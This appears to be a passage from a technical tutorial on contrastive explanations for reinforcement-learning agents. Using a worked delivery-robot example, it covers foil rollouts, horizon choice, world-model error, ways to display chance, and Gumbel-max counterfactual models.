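R_I(sᵢ, a_f) = (λ_f / λ) × w(sᵢ, sₜ) × [R(sᵢ, a_f) − R(sᵢ, a_t)] × (1 + ε)

Here a_t is the agent's own action, R is the ordinary reward and λ is the agent's discount factor (written γ above). The other parts control how firmly and for how long the foil policy follows the question.

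- **The weight w** makes the bonus fade as the simulation moves away from the starting state. It equals exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance between the two states and σ sets how fast the bonus fades. The weight is 1 at the start, 0.37 at a distance of σ, 0.02 at 2σ and 0.0001 at 3σ.
- **The rule n ≥ 3σ** follows from these numbers. By 3σ the bonus has all but vanished and the foil policy has turned back into the agent's own. The rule treats steps and distance as interchangeable, which fails if the agent stands still or walks in circles.
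- **The margin ε** is greater than 0 and sets how strongly the policy prefers the named action.
- **The discount factor λ_f** sets how far ahead Q_I looks. According to the paper, a value of 0 makes the agent take the named action at every step near the start. With a value near 1, the agent may do something else first if that gives it more chances to take the named action later.

The printed formula doesn't quite match the text around it. If the agent's own action earns a larger immediate reward, the square bracket is negative and the bonus becomes a penalty. At the junction, the first step earns a reward of −1 on either route, so the bracket is zero and the ramp gets no bonus. Setting λ_f to 0 also removes the bonus, because λ_f multiplies everything else. The formula works for the shortsighted case if we drop the ratio and put the gap in long-run value, Q_t(sᵢ, a_t) − Q_t(sᵢ, a_f), in the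 bracket. With ε = 0.1, the ramp's bonus is then 1.9 × 1.1 = 2.09, which raises its value to 10.19, just above the detour's.

In this version, the simulated robot keeps taking the named action only while w × (1 + ε) is greater than 1, which means while d is less than σ√ln(1 + ε). This limit is 0.31σ for ε = 0.1 and 0.83σ for ε = 1, far short of 3σ. Suppose the porter asks for a slow crossing and the maker sets σ to 2 steps and ε to 1. The simulated robot moves slowly for two steps, then hurries from the third, so the video shows a crossing that neither the porter nor the robot would have chosen. For the robot to stay slow for all six steps, σ has to be a little over 6.

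Van der Waa and colleagues chose this gradual method over forcing the viewer's actions because it lets the agent depart from the actions the viewer asked about where another action brings more reward in the long run, and because the simulation still reflects how the agent selects actions. Both properties help if the viewer has only a rough idea in mind, but they are drawbacks if the viewer has a definite plan, because the rollout may depart from it without the viewer knowing. A maker who uses this method should report how many steps followed the viewer's plan.

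### What the pilot survey found

Van der Waa and colleagues also asked whether people prefer explanations of single actions or of whole policies. They showed 82 participants pairs of written explanations of the grid agent's behaviour. Participants picked the more helpful one in each pair, then said which properties had guided their choices. They favoured explanations that addressed the agent's strategy and gave plenty of information.

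This modestly supports comparing courses of action instead of single moves. The researchers caution that the grid was so simple that the best next action was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of one action seem trivial. The survey also recorded what people preferred without testing what they understood, and the two can differ. In the COViz study that let participants compare explanations, they answered the most questions correctly with the combination of videos and reward charts, yet just over half of them ranked it last.

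### Replanning under a constraint

Some agents choose their actions with a planner instead of a learned policy. A planner is a program that takes a description of the available actions, a starting state and a goal, and works out a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For these agents, *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) turns the viewer's question into a constraint and uses the planner to find a new plan that satisfies it. The viewer specifies only the part of the plan they care about, and the planner works out the other actions.

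The researchers first collected 168 questions from 15 people who had watched plans in three settings. Thirty-five of the questions were about why the plan used one action in a given state instead of another. To answer such a question, the system keeps the plan up to that state, carries out the action the viewer suggested and replans from there towards the original goal.

In the paper's example, two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between shelves. The viewer asks why Tom prepares a shelf instead of picking up the pallet beside him. If Tom picks up the pallet, both robots are holding pallets and no shelf is ready. A robot can't prepare a shelf while it holds a pallet, and it can't put a pallet down on an unprepared shelf, so no plan can reach the goal. This answer is stronger than a rollout of one policy because it rules out every possible follow-up.

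A planner can also satisfy a constraint without making any use of the action the viewer suggested. When Krarup and colleagues required Tom to prepare an extra shelf, the planner had him do so and then carry on with the original plan. The total time rose from about 20 to 23 units and the extra shelf served no purpose, much like a driving agent that swerves once and returns to its lane. When they then required the action to contribute to a goal, Tom put a pallet on the extra shelf and picked it up again, and the plan took 29 units. With their method, the viewer can keep adding constraints until the plan resembles what they had in mind.

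Replanning answers a third question about the junction, which is how high a return is possible after taking the ramp. If the planner's model includes the slow crossing, the planner will find a return of at least 12.46 without any hint from the porter. But a learned agent that hurries would not have achieved that return, so the higher figure can't explain why the agent rated the ramp at 8.1.

### Separating the action from the follow-up

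When the agent's follow-up and the viewer's plan lead to different verdicts, the maker should show both. At the junction, this means three rollouts, or three sets of them: the detour, the ramp at the robot's speed and the ramp at the porter's speed. Hurrying makes the crossing 4.36 points worse, which is more than twice the 1.9 points by which the detour beats the hurried crossing.

A fair comparison of the two routes also requires equally good driving on both. Comparing the robot's detour with the porter's ramp mixes a difference in route with a difference in skill. If the porter could complete the detour in 7 steps, the detour's return would be 13 and it would be the better route after all.

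The labels should name the continuation as well as the action, for example "Ramp, at the robot's usual speed: 8.1" and "Ramp, at the slow speed you described: 12.46". The porter can then see that the robot avoids the ramp because it would cross too fast, and an engineer can see that the robot needs to learn to slow down.

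## Setting how far to simulate

A video that ends seven steps after the choice at the junction makes the detour look like a mistake. The robot on the detour is still in a corridor with its parcel, while a robot that took the ramp and didn't slip delivered its parcel three steps earlier.

The maker of the explanation has to set the horizon. A short horizon cuts off later consequences, but a long one fills the display with later decisions. An 80-step rollout contains 80 actions, and the viewer asked about only one of them. If a world model generates the futures, its errors also build up with every step.

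Amitai and colleagues chose a horizon of k = 7 for COViz in their highway task, and they tied that number to the environment. With too few steps, the difference between the two actions has no time to show, and with more steps, later states have more influence on what the viewer sees. Their training runs lasted up to 80 steps, so the viewer sees less than a tenth of a full run. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) had compared pairs of agents over ten steps on the same highway and over five in the game Frogger. Both COViz user studies used seven steps, so they don't show whether viewers would have understood more with four or fourteen.

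### Opposite explanations of one decision

At the junction, which action looks better depends on the horizon. The table gives the robot's expected total reward by each step, averaged over the ramp's two branches and assuming the robot crosses at its usual speed.

| Horizon in steps | Detour | Ramp | In the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −2 | Neither |
| 3 | −3 | −9 | Detour, by 6 |
| 4 | −4 | 8.1 | Ramp, by 12.1 |
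| 7 | −7 | 8.1 | Ramp, by 15.1 |
| 9 | −9 | 8.1 | Ramp, by 17.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.1 | Detour, by 1.9 |

The ramp's expected total drops to −9 at step 3 because the robot has a one-in-ten chance of slipping (0.9 × −3 + 0.1 × −63). It recovers at step 4, when the robot delivers in the other nine cases out of ten. The detour loses a point per step until the robot delivers at step 10. Someone who stops the simulation at step 3 would explain that the detour avoids a danger, while someone who stops at step 7 would have to explain why the robot made what looks like a bad choice.

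The three-step version correctly ranks the detour above the ramp. But it leaves out the ramp's advantage while including its danger, so the detour's lead looks three times as large as it is.

Robots that plan with short rollouts run into the same problem. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a planner that simulated five steps ahead and picked the actions that brought the robot's hand and the objects closest to a target. It used the real simulator, so its predictions were perfect. On 16 simulated manipulation tasks, it succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. Distant targets are harder partly because a good action can lead away from the target at first, as when a gripper has to move into position before it grasps. A five-step video of such a movement would presumably puzzle a human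 viewer.

### Splitting a value into steps

Instead of betting on one horizon, the maker can show what to expect at each step. Ruggeri and colleagues' *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* defines the expected future outcome O_h(s, a) as the average outcome h steps after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The outcome can be the reward, or an event such as a delivery, in which case O_h is the probability of the event at that step. If the outcome is the reward, the Q-value is their discounted sum:

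Q(s, a) = O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …

For the ramp, the expected rewards are −1, −1, −7 and 17.1, which add up to 8.1. The detour has nine rewards of −1 and then one of 19, which add up to 10.

The obvious way to estimate these numbers is to run many rollouts and average them. Ruggeri and colleagues avoid this with a method from De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, which learns a separate value for each horizon:

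1. The one-step value of an action is the average reward that immediately follows it.
2. The two-step value is that reward plus the one-step value of whatever the policy does in the next state.
3. In general, the h-step value is the immediate reward plus γ times the (h − 1)-step value at the next state.

The maker then subtracts each value from the next to get the outcome at a single step. With discounting, the maker also divides the difference by the discount for that step. The ramp's three-step value is −9 and its four-step value is 8.1, so the reward expected at step 4 is 17.1.

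The method suits foils because it can learn from experience collected by a more exploratory policy, including actions the agent itself would never take. It needs no simulator when someone asks for an explanation. But the training data must include the foil often enough, and developers have to store a set of values for every horizon.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a simulated taxi on a small grid. Each move uses a unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. The reward is 10 for picking up the passenger, 20 for dropping them off, −1 for each move and −100 for running out of fuel. The researchers trained a near-optimal policy and then learned the probability of six events, such as refuelling or a drop-off, at each of the next 30 steps.

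With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off around step 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and drop them off between steps 23 and 29. A seven-step video would have shown the pick-up in the first case and the start of refuelling in the second, but neither drop-off.

They also compared going south, the taxi's choice in another state, with going east. Going south led to a pick-up around step 2 and a drop-off around step 7, with about an even chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Going east meant refuelling first. South had the higher expected return from step 2 onwards. At step 5, it also seemed to have a lower risk of running out of fuel, but this advantage disappeared at step 6 because the two routes carried similar risks. South's lasting advantage was a shorter trip without a refuelling stop. A viewer who stopped at step 5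 would have correctly concluded that south was better, but wrongly attributed this to a lower fuel risk.

When Ruggeri and colleagues checked the learned probabilities against exact values, the mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event. But the largest errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 for the actions the taxi chose and from about 0.2 to 0.8 for the actions it didn't choose. An error of 0.8 can make a near-certain event look unlikely, so an individual foil's curve may be badly wrong even though the average error is small.

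Most errors were underestimates, because the learned values start at zero and an underestimate at one horizon lowers the estimate at the next. So a curve that fades out at late steps may mean the method hasn't learned enough, not that nothing happens there. Ruggeri and colleagues label the leftover probability "terminated/unknown" for this reason. They did not test whether the curves help people understand an agent.

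### What a cut-off can leave out

If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the rewards after the first H steps can add or subtract at most

γ^H + γ^(H+1) + γ^(H+2) + … = γ^H / (1 − γ)

This limit doubles for a comparison of two actions, because one could earn the highest possible reward at every later step and the other the lowest. With γ = 0.9, no value can exceed 10, and the limits are as follows.

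| Horizon H | Most that one value can leave out | Most that a difference can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.78 | 9.57 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 2.43 |
| 30 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| 44 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The limit for one value first falls below 0.1 at 44 steps, and the limit for a difference at 51. With γ = 0.99, the limit for one value first falls below 0.1 at 688 steps.

These are worst cases and often not useful. The taxi agent learned with a discount factor of 0.99. With rewards scaled to between −1 and 1, a 30-step horizon could then leave out 74 of a possible 100. Thirty steps are enough for the taxi because its trips usually end by then, which the formula doesn't include. For our robot, which doesn't discount, the formula divides by zero, and the maker has to rely on every trip ending within ten steps.

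Discounting also limits how far ahead it makes sense to look. An agent with γ = 0.9 gives a reward at step 45 less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one, so an event that far away can hardly explain its choice. If our robot discounted at this rate, the ramp would be worth 4.9 and the detour 1.2, so it would take the ramp. Any totals shown beside a video should use the agent's discount factor, because a delivery at step 10 looks as prominent in the video as one at step 4.

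### Errors that build up in a learned simulator

Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly 98% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them. The chance that a rollout of H steps is entirely correct is 0.98^H, which is 87% for 7 steps and 55% for 30. A comparison needs two correct rollouts, and the chance of getting both is 75% for 7 steps and 30% for 30. This accuracy is realistic for some models. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that language models trained on two text-based environments predicted the next state correctly 99% and 98% of the time.

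Most prediction errors are a matter of degree, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the error after H steps can grow roughly in proportion to L^H, where L is the factor by which a single step can stretch the distance between two nearby states. If L is 1.1, an early error can almost double in 7 steps and become 17 times as large in 30, whereas early errors fade if L is below 1.

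Errors affect totals more than single states because a total adds up the errors from every step. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error in the return that can grow with the square of the horizon, so doubling the horizon can quadruple the bound.

How fast errors grow with the length of a rollout varies a great deal across current models and tasks. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four models on simple physical tasks. MoSim's errors were fairly low at first but grew exponentially, while those of the other three changed much less. On a task with a spinning object, errors even fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

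*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) found that error grew slowly in another model, and compared that error with the error of a forecast in which nothing moves.

| Steps in the environment | Model's error as a share of the "nothing moves" error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6% |
| 25 | 9.0% |
| 50 | 15.2% |
| 75 | 18.9% |

These results don't show the collapse that the simple multiplication predicts. However, the "nothing moves" forecast probably gets worse over time too, so the model's absolute error may have grown faster than these percentages do. The test also replayed recorded actions, but half of a contrastive explanation consists of actions the agent did not take. *CST-WM* (2026), which studies agents that keep a moving target in view, reports that accuracy on the actions an agent took does not carry over to those it didn't take. A maker who checks a world model only on the agent's past runs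 may therefore trust the foil's rollout for too many steps.

A simulated rollout can be wrong without looking wrong. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) studied DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent, on a simulated two-legged walker. They made the floor more slippery until the walker's reward fell from about 650 to about 200, then measured how far each imagined step departed from plain continuation of the current motion. Over 64 steps, this measure changed with friction in the real physics but stayed flat in the imagined rollouts. Over 16 steps, it didn't change with friction even in the real physics, because slips take several footfalls to add up.

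This is a problem for a comparison that depends on a wet ramp, since a world model might simulate nearly the same crossing whether the ramp is wet or dry. The evidence is limited to one walker and one family of models. The model also received only five real frames, less than one full stride, before it began to simulate, and Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge that these frames may not have contained enough information about the floor.

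Longer rollouts can work better even though their errors compound. When Alrasheed and colleagues gave their planner a learned model and distant goals, it succeeded in 23% of episodes with five-step rollouts, or 30% if it could replan from new observations. Rollouts that reached as far as the goal raised the success rate to 47%. *DRILL* (2026) trained robot policies on imagined rollouts of different lengths. Its best version scored 74.4 at 20 steps, 83.4 at 100 and 78.6 at 200. The scores of a rival method, WMPO, fell throughout that range, from 67.4 to 49.8.

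The best simulation length depends on the model, so developers have to measure it. One way is to take foil actions from a few dozen test states in the real environment or an exact simulator, and note the step at which the world model starts to get the relevant events wrong. Explanation also requires a more accurate model than planning or training does, because a planner only needs its model to rank the better action first, while a viewer takes the pictures as a record of what would have happened.

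### The last-state score

The score that COViz uses to choose which moments to show compares only the last states of the two rollouts:

score = |V(last state after the fact) − V(last state after the foil)|

Here V is the return that the agent expects from a state onwards. Amitai and Amir devised the score to compare two agents.

The score leaves out the reward collected on the way to the last states, so it is not quite the estimated loss from choosing the foil over the fact, which is how Amitai and colleagues describe it. This omission has a large effect at the junction (for the ramp, the table again averages over both branches).

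| Horizon in steps | Still to come on the detour | Still to come on the ramp | Last-state score | Detour's lead in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 13 | 17.1 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 17 | 0 | 17 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

At step 7, the robot on the detour can still earn 20 for its delivery, minus 1 for each of the three remaining steps. On the ramp, the trip is over and the robot can earn nothing more. The resulting score of 17 ranks this choice among the most important the robot faces. Three steps later, both trips are over and the score is 0, as if the choice didn't matter.

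The absolute value also hides which option's last state is worth more. At step 3 the ramp's is worth more than the detour's, because the damage from the average slip has already happened and the delivery is about to come, but a maker who sees only "4.1" can't tell that. Keeping the sign would also help to find mistakes, since a foil that ends in a better state than the agent's choice is worth checking.

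The score probably works better on the highway, where no delivery ends one rollout early. But the driving agents also earned reward during the trip. One earned 8 for a lane change, and a foil that made it miss a lane change but ended in the same state would score 0.

The repair is to add the collected reward to the value of the last state:

lead = (collected by fact + γ^k V) − (collected by foil + γ^k V)

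where each V belongs to that rollout's own last state. If V is accurate and the maker averages over chance, the lead comes out at 1.9 for every k in the example. V must also belong to the policy that the rollout follows after the cut-off. If the porter's slow crossing ends halfway up the ramp, the robot's own V describes a robot that hurries the rest of the way.

### Where to stop

The maker can end the simulation in at least five ways. They lead to different conclusions about the detour and the ramp.

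| Stopping rule | Stops at step | Expected result the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon, k = 7 | 7 | Ramp ahead by 15.1 |
| End of both trips | 10 | Detour ahead by 1.9 |
| Futures rejoin | 10, if the robot doesn't slip | Detour ahead by 1.9 |
| Gap in collected reward stays the same for two steps | 2 | A tie |
| Cut-off at 7, with the remaining value beside it | 7 | Detour ahead by 1.9 |

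**A fixed horizon** keeps all videos the same length and is easy to explain. It is also the common choice. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), for example, defines an outcome as the state that an agent reaches after a set number of steps. But important events happen after different numbers of steps, so a horizon that suits lane changes may end before any delivery is complete.

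Simulating to **the end of the run** leaves nothing out and is the best choice for a ten-step trip. A highway driving task has no destination, so the run ends where the programmer chose to stop it, after the agent has made dozens more decisions.

**The point where the futures rejoin** is a natural place to stop simulating, because from there the same policy leads to the same expected future. Any difference in reward has arisen by then. One future may reach the shared state later than the other, so the maker should allow for delays when looking for this point. A robot that waits one step at the junction is back in its starting state and then takes the detour one step late, so the maker can stop there and report a loss of 1. In traffic, two futures rarely reach exactly the same state, so someone has to decide how similar the states must be.

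Stopping the simulation at **the point where the gap settles** fails when rewards come late. At the junction, the gap is zero for the first two steps. From step 4 to step 9 it changes by only one point per step, then jumps by 19. A safer rule is to stop only when the lead is too large to be reversed. At step 4 the ramp leads by 12.1, but the detour can still gain 14, so the simulation has to continue.

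The rule works well when the outcomes differ only in timing. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine shoots at its enemies. The agent expects a reward soon if it fires now, and the same reward slightly later if it does nothing. After both of these times, the expected rewards are the same, so a longer video would add nothing.

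**A cut-off with the remaining value** lets the maker keep the video short without changing the result. Towers and colleagues get the necessary numbers by changing the agent's network. For each action, it outputs the expected reward at each of the next N steps and one number for all later reward, instead of a single Q-value. Retraining Atari agents this way had little effect on their scores. In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest, with a Q-value of 3.26, or down past a row of coins, with a Q-value of 3.52. It collects the coins one at a time from the second step, but reaches the chest only at the fifth. A display that stopped after four steps would show no reward for the chest unless it also printed the 3.26 still to come.

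For longer horizons, the network can group its forecasts, for example into six blocks of five steps instead of thirty single steps. This loses little information where the agent can't predict the timing anyway. In Space Invaders, the agent of Towers and colleagues predicted rewards 6 and 15 steps ahead with high confidence, but its forecast for the fourth reward was spread over steps 30 to 40.

The simulation and the video can have different horizons. With an exact simulator, the maker can run both futures until the trips end or the remainder is too small to matter, and show only the part where they differ. With a world model, the simulation should stop where the model is no longer accurate on foil actions. A label for a seven-step video could read "Detour: −7 so far, 17 still to come. Ramp: 8.1 so far on average, nothing still to come."

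The label should also state where the remaining value comes from, because the agent's estimate may be wrong. Suppose the robot never slips on the ramp, but its network assigns the ramp a value of −20. Two steps up the ramp, the network's estimate might be −18, while the simulation gives +18. Printing both numbers shows an engineer that the robot avoided the ramp because of a bad estimate.

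## Showing chance

A video shows one future at a time, but a trip over the ramp can end in a delivery or, one time in ten, in a slip. The maker can present the ramp in at least seven ways, only some of which make it look better than the detour, which always returns 10.

| Display | What the viewer sees for the ramp | Which route looks better |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely path | Delivery at step 4, return 16 | Ramp, by 6 |
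| One sampled run | Delivery in 90% of videos, a slip in 10% | Ramp, in 90% of videos |
| Average of ten sampled runs | 16 with no slip, 8.1 with one, less with more | Ramp, in 35% of samples |
| Expected return | 8.1 | Detour, by 1.9 |
| Event probabilities | 90% delivery at step 4, 10% damage at step 3 | Depends on how much the viewer minds damage |
| Best case | Delivery at step 4, return 16 | Ramp, by 6 |
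| Worst case | Damage at step 3, return −63 | Detour, by 73 |

### The most likely path

*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* describes a path that takes the most probable next state at every step. It also mentions an alternative, a Markov chain, which maps the possible states and the probability of each move between them. At the junction, the most likely path is a clean crossing of the ramp, so the robot seems to lose six points for no reason by taking the detour. The robot avoids the ramp because of a less likely outcome, which the most probable path leaves out.

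The method can even leave out an event that is very likely to happen. If a longer ramp has a 10% chance of a slip at each of 22 steps, the robot has about a 90% chance of slipping somewhere. But at each step it is more likely to stay upright than to slip, so the video again shows a crossing without a slip.

Taking the most likely step each time doesn't always produce the most likely path. Suppose a robot enters hall A with probability 0.6 and hall B with probability 0.4. Hall A has three equally likely exits and hall B has one. Taking the most likely step first leads into hall A and then through one of its exits, a path with probability 0.2, while the path through hall B has probability 0.4.

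Ruggeri and colleagues object that the most likely path can leave out a significant part of what might happen, and that finding it requires a fully known model of the environment. The second objection is weaker than it seems, because Van der Waa and colleagues allow a learned model. But leaving out outcomes is a serious problem wherever an unlikely event greatly affects the return. For example, the slip has a probability of only 0.1 but lowers the ramp's expected return by 7.9 points.

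### How many runs to simulate

A video of a single sampled run shows the same clean crossing 90% of the time. In the other 10% of videos the robot breaks, and the viewer will probably think the ramp is far more dangerous than it is. The COViz algorithm stores one foil rollout per state, so it shows a single sampled run wherever the environment involves chance.

More runs help, but how many are needed depends on what they are for. If the robot slips on 10% of trips, the chance that n runs include at least one slip is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 95% at 29 runs. If it slipped on only 1% of trips, the maker would need 299 runs to exceed 95%.

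Estimating the average takes far more runs than showing a slip. The standard deviation of the ramp's return, which measures how widely single trips spread around the average, is 79 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 23.7. The average of n runs has a standard error of 23.7/√n. A common rule of thumb is to rely on a gap only if it is at least two standard errors wide, which takes about 620 runs for the detour's lead of 1.9.

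| Runs of the ramp | Chance that at least one shows a slip | Chance that their average beats the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 29 | 95% | 43% |
| 620 | Almost 100% | About 2% |

The average does slightly worse with 29 runs than with ten, because two slips in 29 runs leave it above 10, while one slip in ten runs brings it below 10.

Viewers don't have to watch 620 videos, because the maker can calculate the average from many runs, or directly from the probabilities if they are known, and show only a few runs. It is better to choose those few in proportion to their probabilities, here nine deliveries and one slip, than to draw them at random, because ten random runs contain exactly one slip only 39% of the time. If the simulator is learned, its samples may also not match the real probabilities. Ruggeri and colleagues warn that a limited set of sampled paths captures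 only a fraction of the full distribution.

### Averages and event probabilities

The expected return of 8.1 ranks the ramp correctly for an agent that maximises its average return, but no single trip returns 8.1. Averaging pictures of the outcomes is worse, because it blends a robot at the door with a robot lying on the ramp.

Some world models produce averages without anyone intending it. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a network trained to minimise squared error learns the average next state. If a robot passes a pillar on the left half the time and on the right the other half, such a network may place the robot inside the pillar. So the maker should check how a world model was trained before presenting its rollout as something that could happen.

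Ruggeri and colleagues treat event probabilities as one kind of expected future outcome. These probabilities show the ramp's two branches separately and let viewers judge for themselves how bad the damage would be. A porter who sends fragile medicine, for example, may give a slip a lower value than the robot's −60.

However, separate probabilities for each event don't show which events occur together. If a display gives a 50% chance of a delay at step 2 and a 50% chance of a missed delivery at step 10, the viewer can't tell whether the delay leads to the missed delivery. A tree diagram shows this, as long as it has only a few branches.

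### Best and worst cases

The worst case suits a safety inspector who wants to know how bad the ramp can get. But a video of the slip looks the same whether slips happen on one trip in ten or one in a million, so the maker has to show the probability beside it. The worst of a few sampled runs is not a reliable substitute for the worst case, because five runs of the ramp include no slip 59% of the time. The maker should also show the same kind of case for both actions. If the ramp's best trip appeared beside the detour's worst, the difference would mostly reflect the maker's selection.

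A worst case can also cover uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. If the building's records put the chance of a slip between 5% and 15%, the ramp's expected return lies between 4.15 and 12.05, and either route could be the better one. In an example from *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), a different drug dose would have prevented harm to a sepsis patient according to the estimated probabilities, but the harm might have happened anyway under other probabilities that fit the data. Their method looks for the fewest changes of action that would have led to the desired outcome under every set of probabilities the data allow.

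A clear display for the junction would show two short videos of the ramp, captioned "9 trips in 10" and "1 trip in 10", with the two routes' expected returns underneath. This advice is based on arithmetic, not on tests with viewers. Neither van der Waa and colleagues' survey nor the COViz studies varied how chance was displayed, so they don't show whether people would read "1 trip in 10" correctly.

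### Shared noise

The detour involves no chance, so only the ramp needs repeated runs. In most environments both futures vary, and the maker can reduce the number of runs needed by using the same chance events in both rollouts (shared noise). In a driving simulator, for example, the same car would brake at the same moment in both futures.

If X is the return after the fact and Y the return after the foil, the variance of their difference is

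Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The covariance, Cov, measures how much the two returns vary together, and equals their correlation times both standard deviations. Suppose crowds in the building delay the robot on both routes, and each route's return has a standard deviation of 10. If the maker draws the crowds separately for each rollout, the correlation is 0 and the variance of the difference is 100 + 100 = 200. If both rollouts have the same crowds and the correlation is 0.9, the variance of the difference is 200 − 2 × 0.9 × 10 × 10 = 20. The maker then needs 23 pairs instead of 222 to detect a lead of 1.9.

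Without shared noise, luck can easily look like an effect of the action. If the differences follow a bell curve, the worse route comes out ahead in 45% of pairs of rollouts with separate crowds. Using the same crowd for both routes reduces this to 34%, which is still too high to rely on a single pair.

Sharing noise can also increase the variance of the difference between two returns. If a crowd that blocks the corridor leaves the ramp empty, one return rises when the other falls. With a correlation of −0.5, the variance of the difference grows from 200 with independent noise to 300. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) work out when sharing noise helps an agent's training. They separate luck that affects every action alike from luck that changes how much the action matters. For groups of four rollouts, sharing is guaranteed to reduce the variance of the training signal, compared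 with independent rollouts, if the standard deviation of the first kind of luck is at least 3.8 times that of the second.

Starting both rollouts from the same random seed may not give them the same chance events. Many simulators draw all their random numbers from one list. Once the two robots act differently, the simulator may use the fifth number for a pedestrian in one rollout and for a door in the other. To prevent this, the programmer can give each source of chance its own list.

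Some agents also choose their actions partly by chance, as a language model does when it samples its next word. Kim and colleagues use the same environment noise across rollouts but sample the agent's choices anew in each one. Anyone who does the same should simulate several continuations of each action, because a lucky choice later in a single run can be mistaken for an effect of the foil.

Shared noise doesn't change the average difference between the outcomes of two actions, X and Y, because the average of X − Y is the average of X minus the average of Y, however the two are correlated. But it determines which two futures appear side by side, and viewers may take the foil's video as a record of what would have happened.

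### What tends to follow and what would have followed

Suppose a robot hurried over the ramp and slipped, and the porter asks whether it would have slipped at the slow speed. The porter may be asking how likely the robot is to slip at the slow speed on future trips, and the answer is 2%. Or the porter may be asking what would have happened at the slow speed on that particular trip. To answer that, we have to take the actual slip into account, since the ramp may have been unusually wet.

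Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call the forward-looking answer interventional and the retrospective one counterfactual. They get a counterfactual answer by inferring the chance events from what happened, then changing the action while keeping those events fixed. By this stricter definition, a rollout that draws new chance events is interventional, even if its developer calls it counterfactual.

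The porter's records show that hurried robots slip on 10% of trips and slow ones on 2%. These records are consistent with several answers about the trip that went wrong.

| Assumption about slips | Chance that the slow robot would also have slipped |
|---|---|
| A slow robot slips only when a hurried one would | 0.02 / 0.10 = 20% |
| Slips at the two speeds are unrelated | 2% |
| A slow robot slips only when a hurried one would not | 0% |

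Longer records wouldn't help, because nobody can send the robot over the ramp twice under identical conditions. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that the same limit applies to any world model that learns only from what happened after the actions taken. In one example, the outcome of the fact is a random number U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The outcome of the foil is U in one world and 1 − U in another. Both worlds produce the same records for each action, but if the fact gave 0.9, the foil would have given 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second. A more accurate model doesn't solve this. A model that infers its own noise and reuses it doesn't either, because it could match the noise to outcomes differently for each action and still make the same predictions.

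The maker of a simulator can replay a run with a different action and the same random numbers, but the result depends on how the programmer turned those numbers into events. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, an action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and the alternative with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. A simple way to pick an outcome is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into stretches of these lengths and draw a random point. If outcome 2 happened, the point lay between 0.25 and 0.50. With the stretches in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same point gives outcome 3 under the alternative. In the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it gives outcome 4. The order doesn't affect how often each outcome occurs, so it goes unnoticed until someone replays a run with a different action.

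### The Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag find outcome 3 unreasonable here, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability. It requires the outcome to stay as observed unless the alternative raises the probability of some other outcome relative to it. Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition and works as follows:

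1. For each possible next state, take the logarithm of its probability and add a random number from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The state with the largest sum is the one that happens. Over many draws, this reproduces the original probabilities.
2. Draw many sets of random numbers, and keep only the sets that lead to the next state that actually occurred.
3. Apply those sets to the foil's probabilities and again take the state with the largest sum.
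4. Repeat this for each later step of the run.

Oberst and Sontag designed the model to check medical policies. It pairs a patient's recorded course with the one a learned policy would have produced, so that a doctor can review the cases where the two differ most. On simulated sepsis patients, this review could expose dangerous assumptions in a policy that standard evaluation had rated too highly.

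The model gives a single answer, but even for the same ramp, that answer depends on how the maker describes the states. If the maker records only whether the robot slips, the slow robot would have slipped in 20% of cases. If the maker also records how far an upright robot has got, the answer drops to 17%, because the hurried and slow robots reach different upright states. If the record includes where a damaged robot lies, and the slow one would fall at a different spot, the answer is 2%.

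### When the observed run no longer informs the alternative

A result proved in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) explains the 2%. If two actions have no possible next states in common, the Gumbel-max model's counterfactual answer is the same as its interventional one. The observed outcome only gives information about the random numbers of states that could have followed the action taken, so if the foil leads to entirely different states, their random numbers keep their original distribution.

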